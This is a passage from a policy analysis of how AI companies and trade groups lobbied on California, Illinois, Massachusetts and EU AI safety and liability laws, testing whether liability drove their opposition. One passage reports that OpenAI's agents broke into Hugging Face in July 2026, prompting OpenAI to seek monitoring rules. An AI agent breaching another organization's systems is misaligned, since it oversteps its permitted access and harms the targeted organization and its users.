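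This objection comes closest to a prediction of deterrence. After someone downloads a model, the developer can't monitor that copy, repair it or switch it off. The developer therefore has to take much of its care before release, and the surest precaution is to keep the model private. A letter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* made the same point about lost control. But Meta had a reason to stress the threat to open models, since it would alarm the many startups that depend on them.

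The trade associations attacked liability most directly. In a letter of May 8, the Software and Information Industry Association and nine other groups argued that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm" and that the new punitive damages had made the bill worse (SIIA 2024). But they also objected to its definitions, incident reports, shutdown rule, perjury clause, new Division and customer checks for cloud companies, and to state regulation of frontier models in general. One of the signatories, the Civil Justice Association of California, campaigns against expanding liability in many industries, so its signature is weak evidence of a concern specific to AI. In August the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* repeated most of these objections for a similar coalition.

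Observers should classify a complaint by its content rather than its heading. For example, in its letter of August 2, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) used the heading "SB 1047 creates new civil liability". Under it, the firm listed the cost of safety protocols, the lack of agreed standards for audits, and the Attorney General's power to seek penalties and shut models down. It did not mention damages for victims, so most of the passage should be classified under compliance and public enforcement.

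The startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech", Local News Matters reported. In the table, a dash means that the point does not appear in the letter or the press account of it. The rows for Meta, Google and Y Combinator are based on press accounts, so a dash in those rows is weaker evidence that the letter omitted the point.

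| Who wrote | Liability for harm | Pre-harm enforcement | Open-weight models | Federal primacy | Startups and the state economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | – | Objects to state agencies as enforcers | Wants federal officials to decide | Main objection | Talent may leave |
| Anthropic, July | Accepts it | Main objection | – | Minor points | Minor point |
| Meta, June | Objects to responsibility for others' uses | Objects to undefined standards | Main objection | – | Less innovation in California |
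| Google | – | – | – | – | California becomes unattractive for AI |
| Andreessen Horowitz, August | Says liability expands, but lists mostly other costs | Strong objection | Says the bill favors closed models | Says the bill burdens interstate commerce | Main objection |
| Y Combinator and founders | Fears jail for developers | Objects to vague language | – | – | Main objection |
| SIIA and nine associations, May | Strong objection | Strong objection | Strong objection | Strong objection | Companies may leave |
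| California Chamber of Commerce coalition, August | Strong objection | Objects to shutdown rule and customer checks | Strong objection | Strong objection | Harm to the whole AI industry |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, August | – | Calls the requirements premature | Strong objection | Strong objection | Harm to small businesses |

When opponents objected to paying for harm, they nearly always meant harm that someone else caused with their model. None argued that a developer should escape liability for its own carelessness, which would have been hard to defend in public.

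For the same reason, a dash is weak evidence that a company had no objection. Local News Matters noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about the bill's whistleblower protections, even in long letters, but Anthropic asked legislators to narrow them. Companies may leave out complaints that would make them look bad. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a co-sponsor of the bill, told the outlet that liability was "alien to tech" and that this was what worried the companies. He could be right about OpenAI, but its letter doesn't support his claim.

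The letters also offer little support for the judgment-proof explanation, which predicts objections to liability for parent companies. The bill had included a clause on affiliated companies since at least March, but neither the associations nor Andreessen Horowitz, whose letter is fourteen pages long, attacked it.

California requires companies to report each quarter how much they spent lobbying the state and which bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill. The filings therefore don't show how much Google or Meta spent lobbying against SB 1047.

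### Anthropic's request for liability

On July 23 Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if the legislature made a long list of changes. The main one was to replace most pre-harm enforcement with a "deterrence model" that held companies responsible for actual catastrophes.

It proposed that every developer of a model costing more than $100 million publish a safety protocol, but the state would not dictate the protocol's contents. Before any harm, the state could act only if a developer failed to publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. The developer would share liability for a catastrophe if a protocol that fell short of best practice had materially contributed to it, even if someone else had misused the model.

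Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It had spent months writing its own safety policy, and still found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product launch. A state agency that had never built frontier models might order the wrong precautions, whereas developers facing liability would have a reason to find the right ones. The company also said that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk.

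Anthropic therefore expected liability to change what developers do and gave this as a reason to enact it. Counting every critical letter as opposition to liability would misclassify Anthropic's. The letter is also hard to reconcile with the popular argument that a company refuses liability because it privately expects a catastrophe. Anthropic said openly that AI systems would probably be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and it accepted the liability.

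Accepting liability for damages may not have cost Anthropic much. The bill already allowed the Attorney General to seek damages, so the company was mostly agreeing to keep an existing clause while asking the state to give up enforcement that would have cost the company money immediately. It also wanted liability to depend on the quality of a developer's protocol. Anthropic had already applied its own policy to two launches and called the burden reasonable. Like company B under negligence, it could expect to meet the standard and owe little, while rivals with weaker protocols were more exposed to liability. Its letter doesn't show that it would have accepted strict liability.

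But in the letter Anthropic also made a concession that lobbyists usually avoid. It wrote that developers "owe a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic downstream uses". It argued that a developer can train a model to refuse, whereas a laptop manufacturer has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using its product. A future plaintiff could quote that passage against Anthropic, which makes the letter better evidence of the company's views than a general statement in favor of safety would be.

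The proposal's main weakness is that a company can't pay damages larger than its assets (the judgment-proof problem). This problem is worst for the largest catastrophes, where enforcement before the harm could add the most. In a second letter, on August 21, Anthropic (2024) mentioned insurance regulation and private regulators as other ways to give companies an incentive, but it did not ask for the bill to include either.

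### What changed in August and who softened

The legislature adopted many of Anthropic's requests. It dropped the Frontier Model Division, the perjury clause and a rule that would have required uniform prices for access to models. It made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care. It also limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent threat. According to Anthropic, the July version would have let the state seek large penalties even if no harm had occurred.

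One change made the bill stricter by moving the start of compulsory audits from 2028 to 2026. The legislature also kept the customer checks for cloud companies and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order a developer to comply before any harm had happened.

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, described the amendments as "loosening legal liability". The amendments mostly loosened enforcement before any harm occurred. After a disaster, the Attorney General could still seek damages and punitive damages.

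Anthropic's position changed accordingly. In its August letter, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It listed deterring downstream harm among the benefits, but it still worried about the audits and about court orders issued before any harm had occurred. This is the reaction we would expect from a company that objected more to enforcement before harm than to liability.

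The other opponents who wrote letters after the bill was amended did not soften their positions. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates the main amended version to August 19, two days before OpenAI announced its opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce acknowledged the changes to the perjury clause but said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. Earlier in August, Andreessen Horowitz had called "reasonable assurance" too vague. The legislature replaced it with "reasonable care", a familiar phrase in tort law, but the Chamber said that this was also unclear.

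Groups that kept opposing the bill after the August amendments may have opposed new regulation in general, or they may have feared liability, since the amended bill kept the damages clause. The amendments help explain Anthropic's objections, but they don't show which motive each remaining opponent had. Testing that would have required a version that removed the damages clause and kept everything else, and no such version existed in 2024. Wiener's later bill, SB 53, came closer. CalMatters quoted him calling it "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill".

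### How much liability the bill would have added

California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. Anthropic described the bill, with Anthropic's own amendments, as mostly "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law". Wiener made a similar claim, and Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability was limited. It argued that software developers usually have contracts with their users, and that California courts defer to such contracts by barring many negligence claims for purely economic loss.

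The firm's point is sound for a customer that loses money when its software fails, but much weaker for the disasters in SB 1047. As Calvin pointed out, a software contract doesn't bind outsiders, and the loss is more than economic when a weapon kills people or an attacker wrecks a utility's power station. For victims of such disasters, the harder questions were whether a developer has a duty to prevent a stranger's crime and whether they could prove the developer had been careless.

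SB 1047 would have made it easier for victims to prove negligence. It stated the duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic misuse, which courts would otherwise have had to work out case by case. It also required developers to publish a protocol, keep detailed test records and produce a yearly audit report, all of which could serve as evidence. Suppose a careless developer's model enables a $500 million attack. If victims had a 30 percent chance of proving negligence under existing law, the developer would expect to pay $150 million. If the new records raised that chance to 50 percent, the expected payment would rise to $250 million, even though victims had gained no new right to sue.

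The same records could protect a careful developer by showing what it had done. Better evidence therefore widens the gap between what careless and careful developers expect to pay, and that gap is the incentive to take more care. The bill could have increased deterrence in this way without adding much to what victims could legally claim.

Private plaintiffs might also have used the bill's standards directly. California courts can presume negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law and so causes the kind of injury the law aims to prevent. The early drafters evidently expected private suits of some kind. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the Frontier Model Division would propose model jury instructions for suits by people injured by a dangerous model. Andreessen Horowitz warned that courts often treat even nonbinding state guidelines as a sign of what is reasonable.

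These claims would have involved real and usually serious injuries, so they give little support to the idea that companies feared nuisance suits. In their letters, OpenAI, Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz and the business groups did not complain about frivolous private lawsuits. The closest complaint was Anthropic's concern about "spurious 'whistleblowing'" by employees.

Ball's worry about an ambitious prosecutor is more plausible. The penalty clause required no minimum loss, the Attorney General could have recovered legal costs, and penalties would have gone into a state fund for public law enforcement.

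### Objections to clauses the bill did not contain

Some of the strongest complaints were about requirements that the bill did not contain. The associations told the Senate that developers were in a "catch-22" because they had to show that a model was safe before training it but could not test it without training it. The Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that developers only had to decide whether they could determine that a model was safe. Those who couldn't were still allowed to train it with safeguards in place.

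SB 1047's perjury clause applied to developers that lied to the state, but Y Combinator wrongly claimed in its letter that developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Andreessen Horowitz made a better argument, based on the clause's actual text. Company officers would have had to swear to uncertain predictions about risk, so their lawyers would have told them to list every danger they could think of, making the certificates less informative. The August amendments resolved this objection.

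The dispute over the shutdown rule, or "kill switch," was more evenly balanced. The Assembly committee assured the open-source community in June that the rule covered only models that developers controlled. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, with some support from the wording. The June text limited the rule to derivatives "controlled by a developer" but did not apply that phrase to the original model. The limit probably still exempted downloaded copies outside the developer's control, because the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. The final text applied the limit to the original model too.

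The firm's claims about startups were weaker. It wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but the bill defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one using a large amount of computing. The firm also cited startups that had raised more than $100 million from investors as evidence that startups often spent that much on training, but the bill's threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model.

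The California Chamber of Commerce raised one false objection and one real one. The bill required developers to take reasonable care, and it excluded harm that their model had not caused or materially enabled. But the Chamber compared them to engine makers who had to guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with their engine, and who were "automatically liable" if somebody did. Its other example, of a stranger who retrains a model on weapons data, described a real duty. The original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent that kind of misuse, unless the stranger's fine-tuning was large enough to make the stranger a developer too. This may be very difficult for a company that publishes its weights.

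Complaints about automatic liability reveal little about how companies expected the actual bill to affect them. Companies that made this complaint either feared liability that the bill did not impose or chose an argument they thought would persuade legislators. The complaint about retrained models is better evidence because it was accurate and the August amendments did not remove the duty it concerned.

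### The reasons Newsom gave for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and the computing used to train them. He argued that a small, specialized model could be as dangerous as a large one, and that regulating only the large ones might give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions. He did not mention liability as a reason for rejecting the bill.

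SIIA and its allies had made the first of these arguments in May, when they said that equating a model's size with its risk made the bill both too broad and too narrow. Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He disagreed with those who said California had no role in regulating risks to national security, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. He also wanted safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors".

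The reasons Newsom gave for his veto do not show that opponents won by attacking liability. A bill that set the same damages for harm but covered models based on their measured risk would have answered his main written objection. He may have had other reasons, since a veto message is a public justification, much like a lobbying letter.

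## Company positions on safety bills with and without liability clauses

If AI companies opposed SB 1047 mainly because of its damages clause, their opposition should have faded when later bills left damages out and returned when bills put them back. California never removed only that clause from SB 1047, but legislators have since written bills with and without damages, and comparing company positions on them is a rough substitute.

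### SB 53 and the missing damages clause

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models. Its recommendations mostly matched the policies he had vetoed but barely touched on legal liability, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Wiener based SB 53 on those recommendations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, describes a bill that required the largest developers to publish and carry out a safety protocol and to report serious incidents to the state. Developers could decide what went into the protocol. Only the Attorney General could sue, and only for a civil penalty, so the bill offered victims no damages.

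Companies complained less about SB 53 than about SB 1047. Transformer reports that opponents had loudly attacked SB 1047's liability provisions but mostly took their complaints about SB 53 to Wiener's office. Those complaints were about needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. We would expect this difference if liability had been a real objection in 2024.

But SB 53 left out much more than damages. It did not require developers to be able to shut down their models, and it did not create a new oversight board. The July version would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final votes. They also raised the annual revenue at which the law applied from $100 million to $500 million. A company that had disliked SB 1047 because of its audits therefore had as much reason to worry less about SB 53 as one that had feared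 damages.

In July, two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the law gave up safety and liability provisions and that tech lobbying weakened it. Even in July, however, the financial threat was penalties that only the Attorney General could seek, so these groups were not fighting a victim's right to damages.

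In OpenAI's letter of August 11, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to treat a developer as meeting California's requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code and had committed to federal testing, so the proposal would have excused it from state rules without any new commitments. The letter does not name SB 53 and mentions liability only once, where Lehane warns of startups facing "a liability regime that pushes them out of California". SB 53 contained no such regime, and the committee was already amending it to spare small companies.

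The policy researcher Miles Brundage suspected that OpenAI simply wanted fewer bills. He pointed out that the company had never set out coherent principles for the federal regulation it said it preferred. If he was right, OpenAI's resistance in 2025 reflected routine opposition to bills more than fear of any particular clause.

Like SB 1047's test records, the safety policies published under SB 53 could become evidence in lawsuits, as Transformer noted. A company that feared lawsuits therefore had some reason to oppose even this bill. Anthropic, which already published its own policy, endorsed the bill.

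### Support for stricter rules in 2026

New York enacted an amended version of its RAISE Act in December 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both voiced support for it while asking for federal rules. The law adds little to the comparison because its transparency requirements closely resemble SB 53's.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law combines the same transparency requirements with third-party audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, and infers that they did not expect compliance to be burdensome.

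OpenAI resisted California's SB 53 in 2025 and endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which imposes stricter duties, less than a year later. Neither bill makes developers pay victims, so the company's position changed without a change in liability. If Illinois had first proposed a damages clause and then deleted it, an observer might have credited the deletion with winning OpenAI's support, when the company may have been ready to support the bill anyway.

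The American Innovators Network, a startup group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, opposed SB 315. The bill applied only to the largest developers, so startups would not have borne its costs directly. The group may have worried that later laws would reach smaller companies, or it may oppose most AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz's own position is also unclear, because it helps fund Leading the Future, a political fund whose advocacy arm endorsed SB 315 after the Illinois House passed it.

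Large developers have also disagreed with one another. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require them to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic was at odds with Google and OpenAI over the proposal. All three could face similar lawsuits after a catastrophe, so a dispute about how often to test models is unlikely to come from different levels of concern about paying damages.

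On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the law's disclosure rules did not cover the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). OpenAI wanted developers to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development and to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. These duties would apply before any harm occurred, and they would not require OpenAI to compensate a company that its agents had hacked.

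OpenAI was already paying for safeguards of this kind. It said they had required "substantial engineering work" and had delayed its research (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A legal duty to maintain them would cost OpenAI little extra, but rivals might have to add them. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" against newer companies, though he also thought they might be necessary. SB 53's revenue threshold would protect most newer companies unless California lowered it.

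The request may also have been meant to reassure regulators and investors after the break-in. Whatever the motive, OpenAI's support for the duties is weak evidence of how it would respond to a bill that made it liable for such an attack.

### The right to sue over chatbots

Laws on companion chatbots brought private lawsuits back into the debate. California defines companion chatbots as AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which likely covers some general-purpose assistants. The state's first such law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and lets an injured person recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus attorney's fees. Oregon and Washington also passed chatbot laws with a private right of action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *April 2026* (2026).

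OpenAI made its clearest choice about private suits that same January. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had proposed a California ballot measure with a private right of action, and OpenAI had proposed a competing measure. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reports that the two organizations merged their proposals and left out the private right of action. The joint measure kept independent audits, age checks and financial penalties, with the Attorney General as enforcer.

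The deleted right to sue may have been expensive. The California Legislative Analyst's Office describes an initiative, apparently Common Sense's original, that let harmed children recover three times their actual damages or, if greater, $5,000 per violation up to $1 million per child. Such suits were a realistic prospect. By March, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group. If seven families each proved $3 million in losses, tripling would raise the total from $21 million to $63 million. EPIC and its allies called on OpenAI to withdraw the joint measure, partly because it limited families' ability to sue. OpenAI and Common Sense later halted the effort.

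This episode comes closer than any of the safety bills to isolating the effect of a liability clause. The subject, state and year were the same, and OpenAI backed a measure that kept public penalties but dropped private suits. The comparison is still imperfect because the merger combined two texts, and Common Sense may have given up the right to sue for its own reasons, such as avoiding a costly campaign against OpenAI.

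The legislature then took up the subject in SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes the version before the committee in July, which would let children who suffered actual harm, or their parents, sue over any violation for actual and punitive damages. Public prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, plus punitive damages.

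No AI developer appears in the committee's list of supporters and opponents, but the trade associations objected to both kinds of enforcement. TechNet complained that companies would face three overlapping routes to court: SB 243's private right of action, the new one and public prosecution. It warned of "duplicative, inconsistent, and abusive litigation". TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association had also opposed another California chatbot bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that they disliked how that bill would interact with the existing right to sue.

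The Chamber-led coalition's main complaint about liability under Adam's Law concerned public prosecutors, who could win punitive damages without proving harm. Each missed notice would also count as a separate violation. If a chatbot failed to show one required notice to 100,000 children, the maximum penalty for negligence, at $5,000 per child, would be $500 million, even if no child had suffered the actual harm needed for a private suit. A company could therefore have more at stake in public enforcement than in private claims.

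The associations also objected to the bill's audits, definitions and default settings. The coalition warned that making companies publish their internal risk analyses could "invite litigation", which supports the idea that companies may resist disclosure rules partly because they fear lawsuits. The American Innovators Network, by contrast, focused on the privacy rules, a vague ban on excessive flattery, and the cost of audits and risk assessments for startups.

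### How companies negotiated Adam's Law

OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, worked with the bill's authors. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a source who described intense negotiations but could not disclose the most contentious points. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved", though OpenAI had an interest in sharing the responsibility. The companies' arguments about the right to sue have mostly stayed private.

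The right to sue survived in a narrower form. California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, which announces the final bill, describes the right as limited to families harmed by violations of the rules on crisis referrals, parental notice, default protections and harmful outputs. As described, the law doesn't let a family sue over a company's skipped audit or poor risk assessment. The July version also called for measures that "prevent" harmful outputs, while the announcement describes liability for failing to take "reasonable measures" to prevent them. If the final text matches the announcement, the standard is close to negligence.

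The narrowing probably reduced deterrence only slightly, because the threat of a suit over a risk assessment mostly leads a company to improve its paperwork. A suit over a harmful conversation or a missing crisis referral gives it a reason to change its chatbot.

Legislators also met some of the associations' objections to the compliance requirements. According to Eichen and Leong (2026), *Adam's Law* repeals the overlapping rules for minors in SB 243 and requires companies to assess risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. The July version had called for annual assessments instead. Legislators kept the independent audits.

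After the bill passed the legislature, O'Leary said OpenAI was "happy to support this bill." OpenAI could therefore accept a private right of action, at least a narrow one. But the bill passed 39–0 in the Senate and 64–4 in the Assembly, so opposing it would have achieved little and would have put the company publicly at odds with Raine's parents. OpenAI's support also doesn't show which of the changes mattered most to the company.

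Forlini reports that Anthropic won an exemption because it does not allow users under 18. Eichen and Leong explain that the exemption is partial, because a company that excludes minors must still check ages and publish how it does so. Anthropic already excluded minors, so the exemption is not evidence that the law changed its conduct. If another company now excludes minors to avoid paying for harm to them, that would be deterrence, but it might equally exclude them to avoid the audits.

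Google has sought exemptions elsewhere. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that the company was helping to write state laws while pushing for loopholes. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes state bills that restrict victims' lawsuits. The most restrictive allow only the attorney general to enforce them. All but Georgia's contained an exception for web applications that could benefit Google and Meta. An exemption removes audits, penalties and lawsuits together, so seeking one doesn't show which of these the company wants to avoid.

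### Positions by company and bill

In the table, "damages" means a bill would make companies pay for harm, and a dash means the company or group has no recorded position. Adam's Law has two columns because its text changed between July and September.

| Company or group | SB 1047, 2024 (damages, public enforcement) | SB 53, 2025 (no damages) | SB 315, 2026 (no damages) | Massachusetts proposal, 2026 (no damages) | Adam's Law, July 2026 (damages, private and public enforcement) | Adam's Law, September 2026 (narrower right to sue) |
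|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Resisted, then asked to strengthen it in 2026 | Endorsed | Opposite side from Anthropic | – | Supported |
| Anthropic | Accepted damages; cautiously favorable after amendments | Endorsed | Endorsed | Opposite side from OpenAI and Google | – | Won lighter duties for services without minors |
| Google | Opposed | – | – | Opposite side from Anthropic | – | Took part in talks |
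| Meta | Opposed | – | – | – | – | Took part in talks |
| Andreessen Horowitz and groups it backs | Opposed | – | One group opposed; another supported it after the House vote | – | Opposed unless amended | – |
| California Chamber of Commerce coalition | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | – | – | Opposed unless amended | – |
| TechNet | – | – | – | – | Opposed unless amended | – |

Every bill in the table that provides for damages also imposes other duties, so a bill mostly about liability would be a better test of developers' attitudes to damages. The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, comes closer because it would let people sue AI developers under product liability law. So do the strict-liability bills in New York and Rhode Island that Gabriel Weil worked on. A developer's letter on one of these bills would be better evidence of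 its attitude than its support for Adam's Law.

### Other explanations for the changes

OpenAI's row doesn't fit the prediction well. OpenAI opposed a bill that allowed damages, but it also resisted one that didn't, and it later supported a bill with a right to sue. Several things other than liability changed over those two years.

SB 1047 concerned catastrophes that had not happened, so a company could attack it as speculative. Adam's Law concerned injuries to children that families were already describing in court, and attacking it would have badly damaged a company's public reputation. Silence or support in 2026 may therefore hide objections that the same company would have stated openly in 2024.

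Federal politics also changed what a company could gain by opposing state AI laws. In 2025 some Republicans in Congress and the White House wanted a moratorium on those laws. Lehane signaled OpenAI's support for one, Forlini reports, and Brockman gave tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, which opposed state laws. While a moratorium seemed possible, delaying a state bill might have meant never having to comply with it. But states kept legislating, and Transformer argued in 2026 that each stricter state law raised what safety advocates would demand in a federal deal. That gives a company a reason to endorse a moderate state law that could serve as a national model. Lehane said in January that he hoped the chatbot ballot measure would become such a model.

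OpenAI's strategy changed at the same time, moving from trying to stop state laws to helping write them, according to Forlini. The Hugging Face break-in may explain OpenAI's request in August, but it can't explain the company's endorsement of SB 315 in the spring, before the break-in.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047, which included damages, even after the bill was amended. Its position on SB 53, which did not include damages, was "oppose unless amended." It took the same position on the July version of Adam's Law, which allowed private suits and punitive damages. Because its opposition did not harden again when damages returned, this is weak evidence that damages decided its position, although the Chamber might have been more willing to compromise on Adam's Law because the bill protected children.

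Anthropic accepted a damages provision in 2024 and endorsed bills without one in 2025 and 2026, so its support, too, does not seem to depend on whether a bill has a liability clause. The shift in complaints between SB 1047 and SB 53 suggests that liability was one of the industry's objections, but it doesn't show how much liability mattered.

### Private suits compared with public enforcement

There is moderate evidence that OpenAI prefers public enforcement to private suits. It backed a ballot measure that allowed only public enforcement when it could help choose the terms, and it accepted a private right of action when the legislature was going to pass one anyway. Evidence about the rest of the industry is more mixed. TechNet singled out private litigation, but the Chamber's coalition complained most specifically about public prosecutors. Anthropic objected mainly to SB 1047 allowing the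 state to enforce it before any harm occurred.

A company might prefer enforcement by an attorney general to private lawsuits because a public office has limited staff and can bring only a few cases, while any injured family can hire a lawyer. If so, private suits make the company more likely to pay for real harm, and its opposition to them is evidence that they could deter harm. But the company might also oppose private suits because it expects lawyers to bring many weak claims.

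The California laws help separate these explanations. SB 243's minimum of $1,000 per violation makes small claims worth bringing, especially if many users sue together. The July version of Adam's Law had no such minimum for private plaintiffs and required actual harm. A company worried only about nuisance suits should have objected much more to the right to sue in SB 243 than to the one in Adam's Law. But TechNet also objected to the right in Adam's Law, describing it as broader and citing its punitive damages. This suggests that TechNet was also worried about large claims from people who had really been hurt. However, TechNet speaks for many companies, so its objection doesn't show that any particular developer would make its chatbot safer to avoid those claims.

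## Who opposed the EU AI Liability Directive and why it was withdrawn

On September 28, 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by AI systems win compensation in national courts. The proposal contained no audits, fines or new regulator, so opposition to it is easier to attribute to liability than opposition to SB 1047. But the EU was adopting another liability law at the same time, which may have left the directive with little to add.

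### One claim with and without the directive

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) would have kept each country's definition of fault but changed how claimants could prove their case. It relied on the AI Act, an EU safety law, then still in draft, that sets requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI. The Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) gave recruitment as an example.

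Suppose an employer's AI system, operating without human review, wrongly rejects a qualified job applicant. She loses €40,000 in pay and suspects that the developer trained the system on poor data. Under ordinary negligence law, she has to prove that the developer was careless, that its carelessness led to the rejection, and that she would otherwise have got the job. Most of the evidence of carelessness is in the developer's files.

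Under the directive, she would first have asked the developer for its records. If it refused, she could have asked a court to order disclosure without first filing a claim, as long as she presented enough facts to make a claim plausible. The court could have ordered only necessary and proportionate disclosure, and would have had to consider trade secrets. If she had then sued and the developer had disobeyed a disclosure order in that case, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care.

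Suppose the records showed that the training data fell below the AI Act's standards. If it was reasonably likely that the bad data had influenced the rejection, the court would have presumed that it had. The developer could have rebutted this presumption, for instance by showing that the system rejected the applicant because she lacked a required licence. She would still have had to prove that the rejection was why she didn't get the job.

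The presumption did not cover paperwork failures, such as not filing a document. For systems that were not high-risk, claimants had no right to disclosure, and the presumption applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. If a recruiter had read the system's recommendation and then decided to reject the applicant, the directive would not have covered the applicant's claim. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) criticizes this exclusion because people often follow an AI system's advice without examining it.

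Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the directive she has a 40 percent chance of proving carelessness. If she succeeds at each earlier step, she has a 25 percent chance of linking the carelessness to the rejection and an 80 percent chance of showing that she would otherwise have got the job. Her overall chance is 8 percent, which makes the claim worth €3,200, so she will not spend €10,000 on a lawsuit. If disclosure raised the first figure to 60 percent and the presumption raised the second to 80 percent, her overall chance would be about 38 percent. The claim would then be worth about €15,400, so she would sue.

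A careless developer that had expected to pay nothing would now expect to pay about €15,400 for each such applicant. A developer with good data would still owe nothing unless the court made a mistake. The directive would have increased the marginal incentive to take care, as would the test records in SB 1047.

The proposed directive still required claimants to prove fault, so it did not impose strict liability. The Commission promised only to consider strict liability and compulsory insurance in a review five years after the directive took effect in national law.

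### Strict liability for software

The EU already had strict liability for defective products under the 1985 Product Liability Directive. In 2022, on the same day it proposed the AI Liability Directive, the Commission proposed a revision of the 1985 directive to cover software, including AI. The EU adopted the revision in October 2024. Under the revised directive, a claimant has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm. Courts can order disclosure of evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove.

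EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives December 9, 2026, as the deadline for member states to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The EU corrected that date from December 9 in the original text.

Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve other countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has since made progress, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the new German law covers apps, software and AI systems from December 9. The delays matter because a directive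 binds companies only through national law, so an injured person in a country that misses the deadline can't sue a company under the directive.

The revised Product Liability Directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of data. Verfassungsblog points out that it doesn't cover purely financial loss, violations of personality rights or damage to property used commercially. Manufacturers also have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may limit it. This defense could matter a great deal for frontier models, because developers often can't predict how their models will behave.

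### What business and consumer groups said

Business associations objected to both the AI Liability Directive and the revised Product Liability Directive. BusinessEurope, a federation of 40 national business associations, opposed strict liability for standalone software in *Product Liability and AI Liability Directives* (2023) and wanted AI to fall under fault-based rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the revised Product Liability Directive extended strict liability to software and AI.

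BusinessEurope welcomed the AI Liability Directive's reliance on fault but objected to its two main mechanisms. It warned that claimants, or competitors posing as claimants, would use disclosure for "fishing expeditions", and that the presumption would in practice make companies "guilty until proven innocent". MedTech Europe (2022), which represents medical device makers, also argued that the presumption reversed the burden of proof. Eurochambres' *European Commission’s proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive (AILD)* (2023) called the protection for trade secrets too vague.

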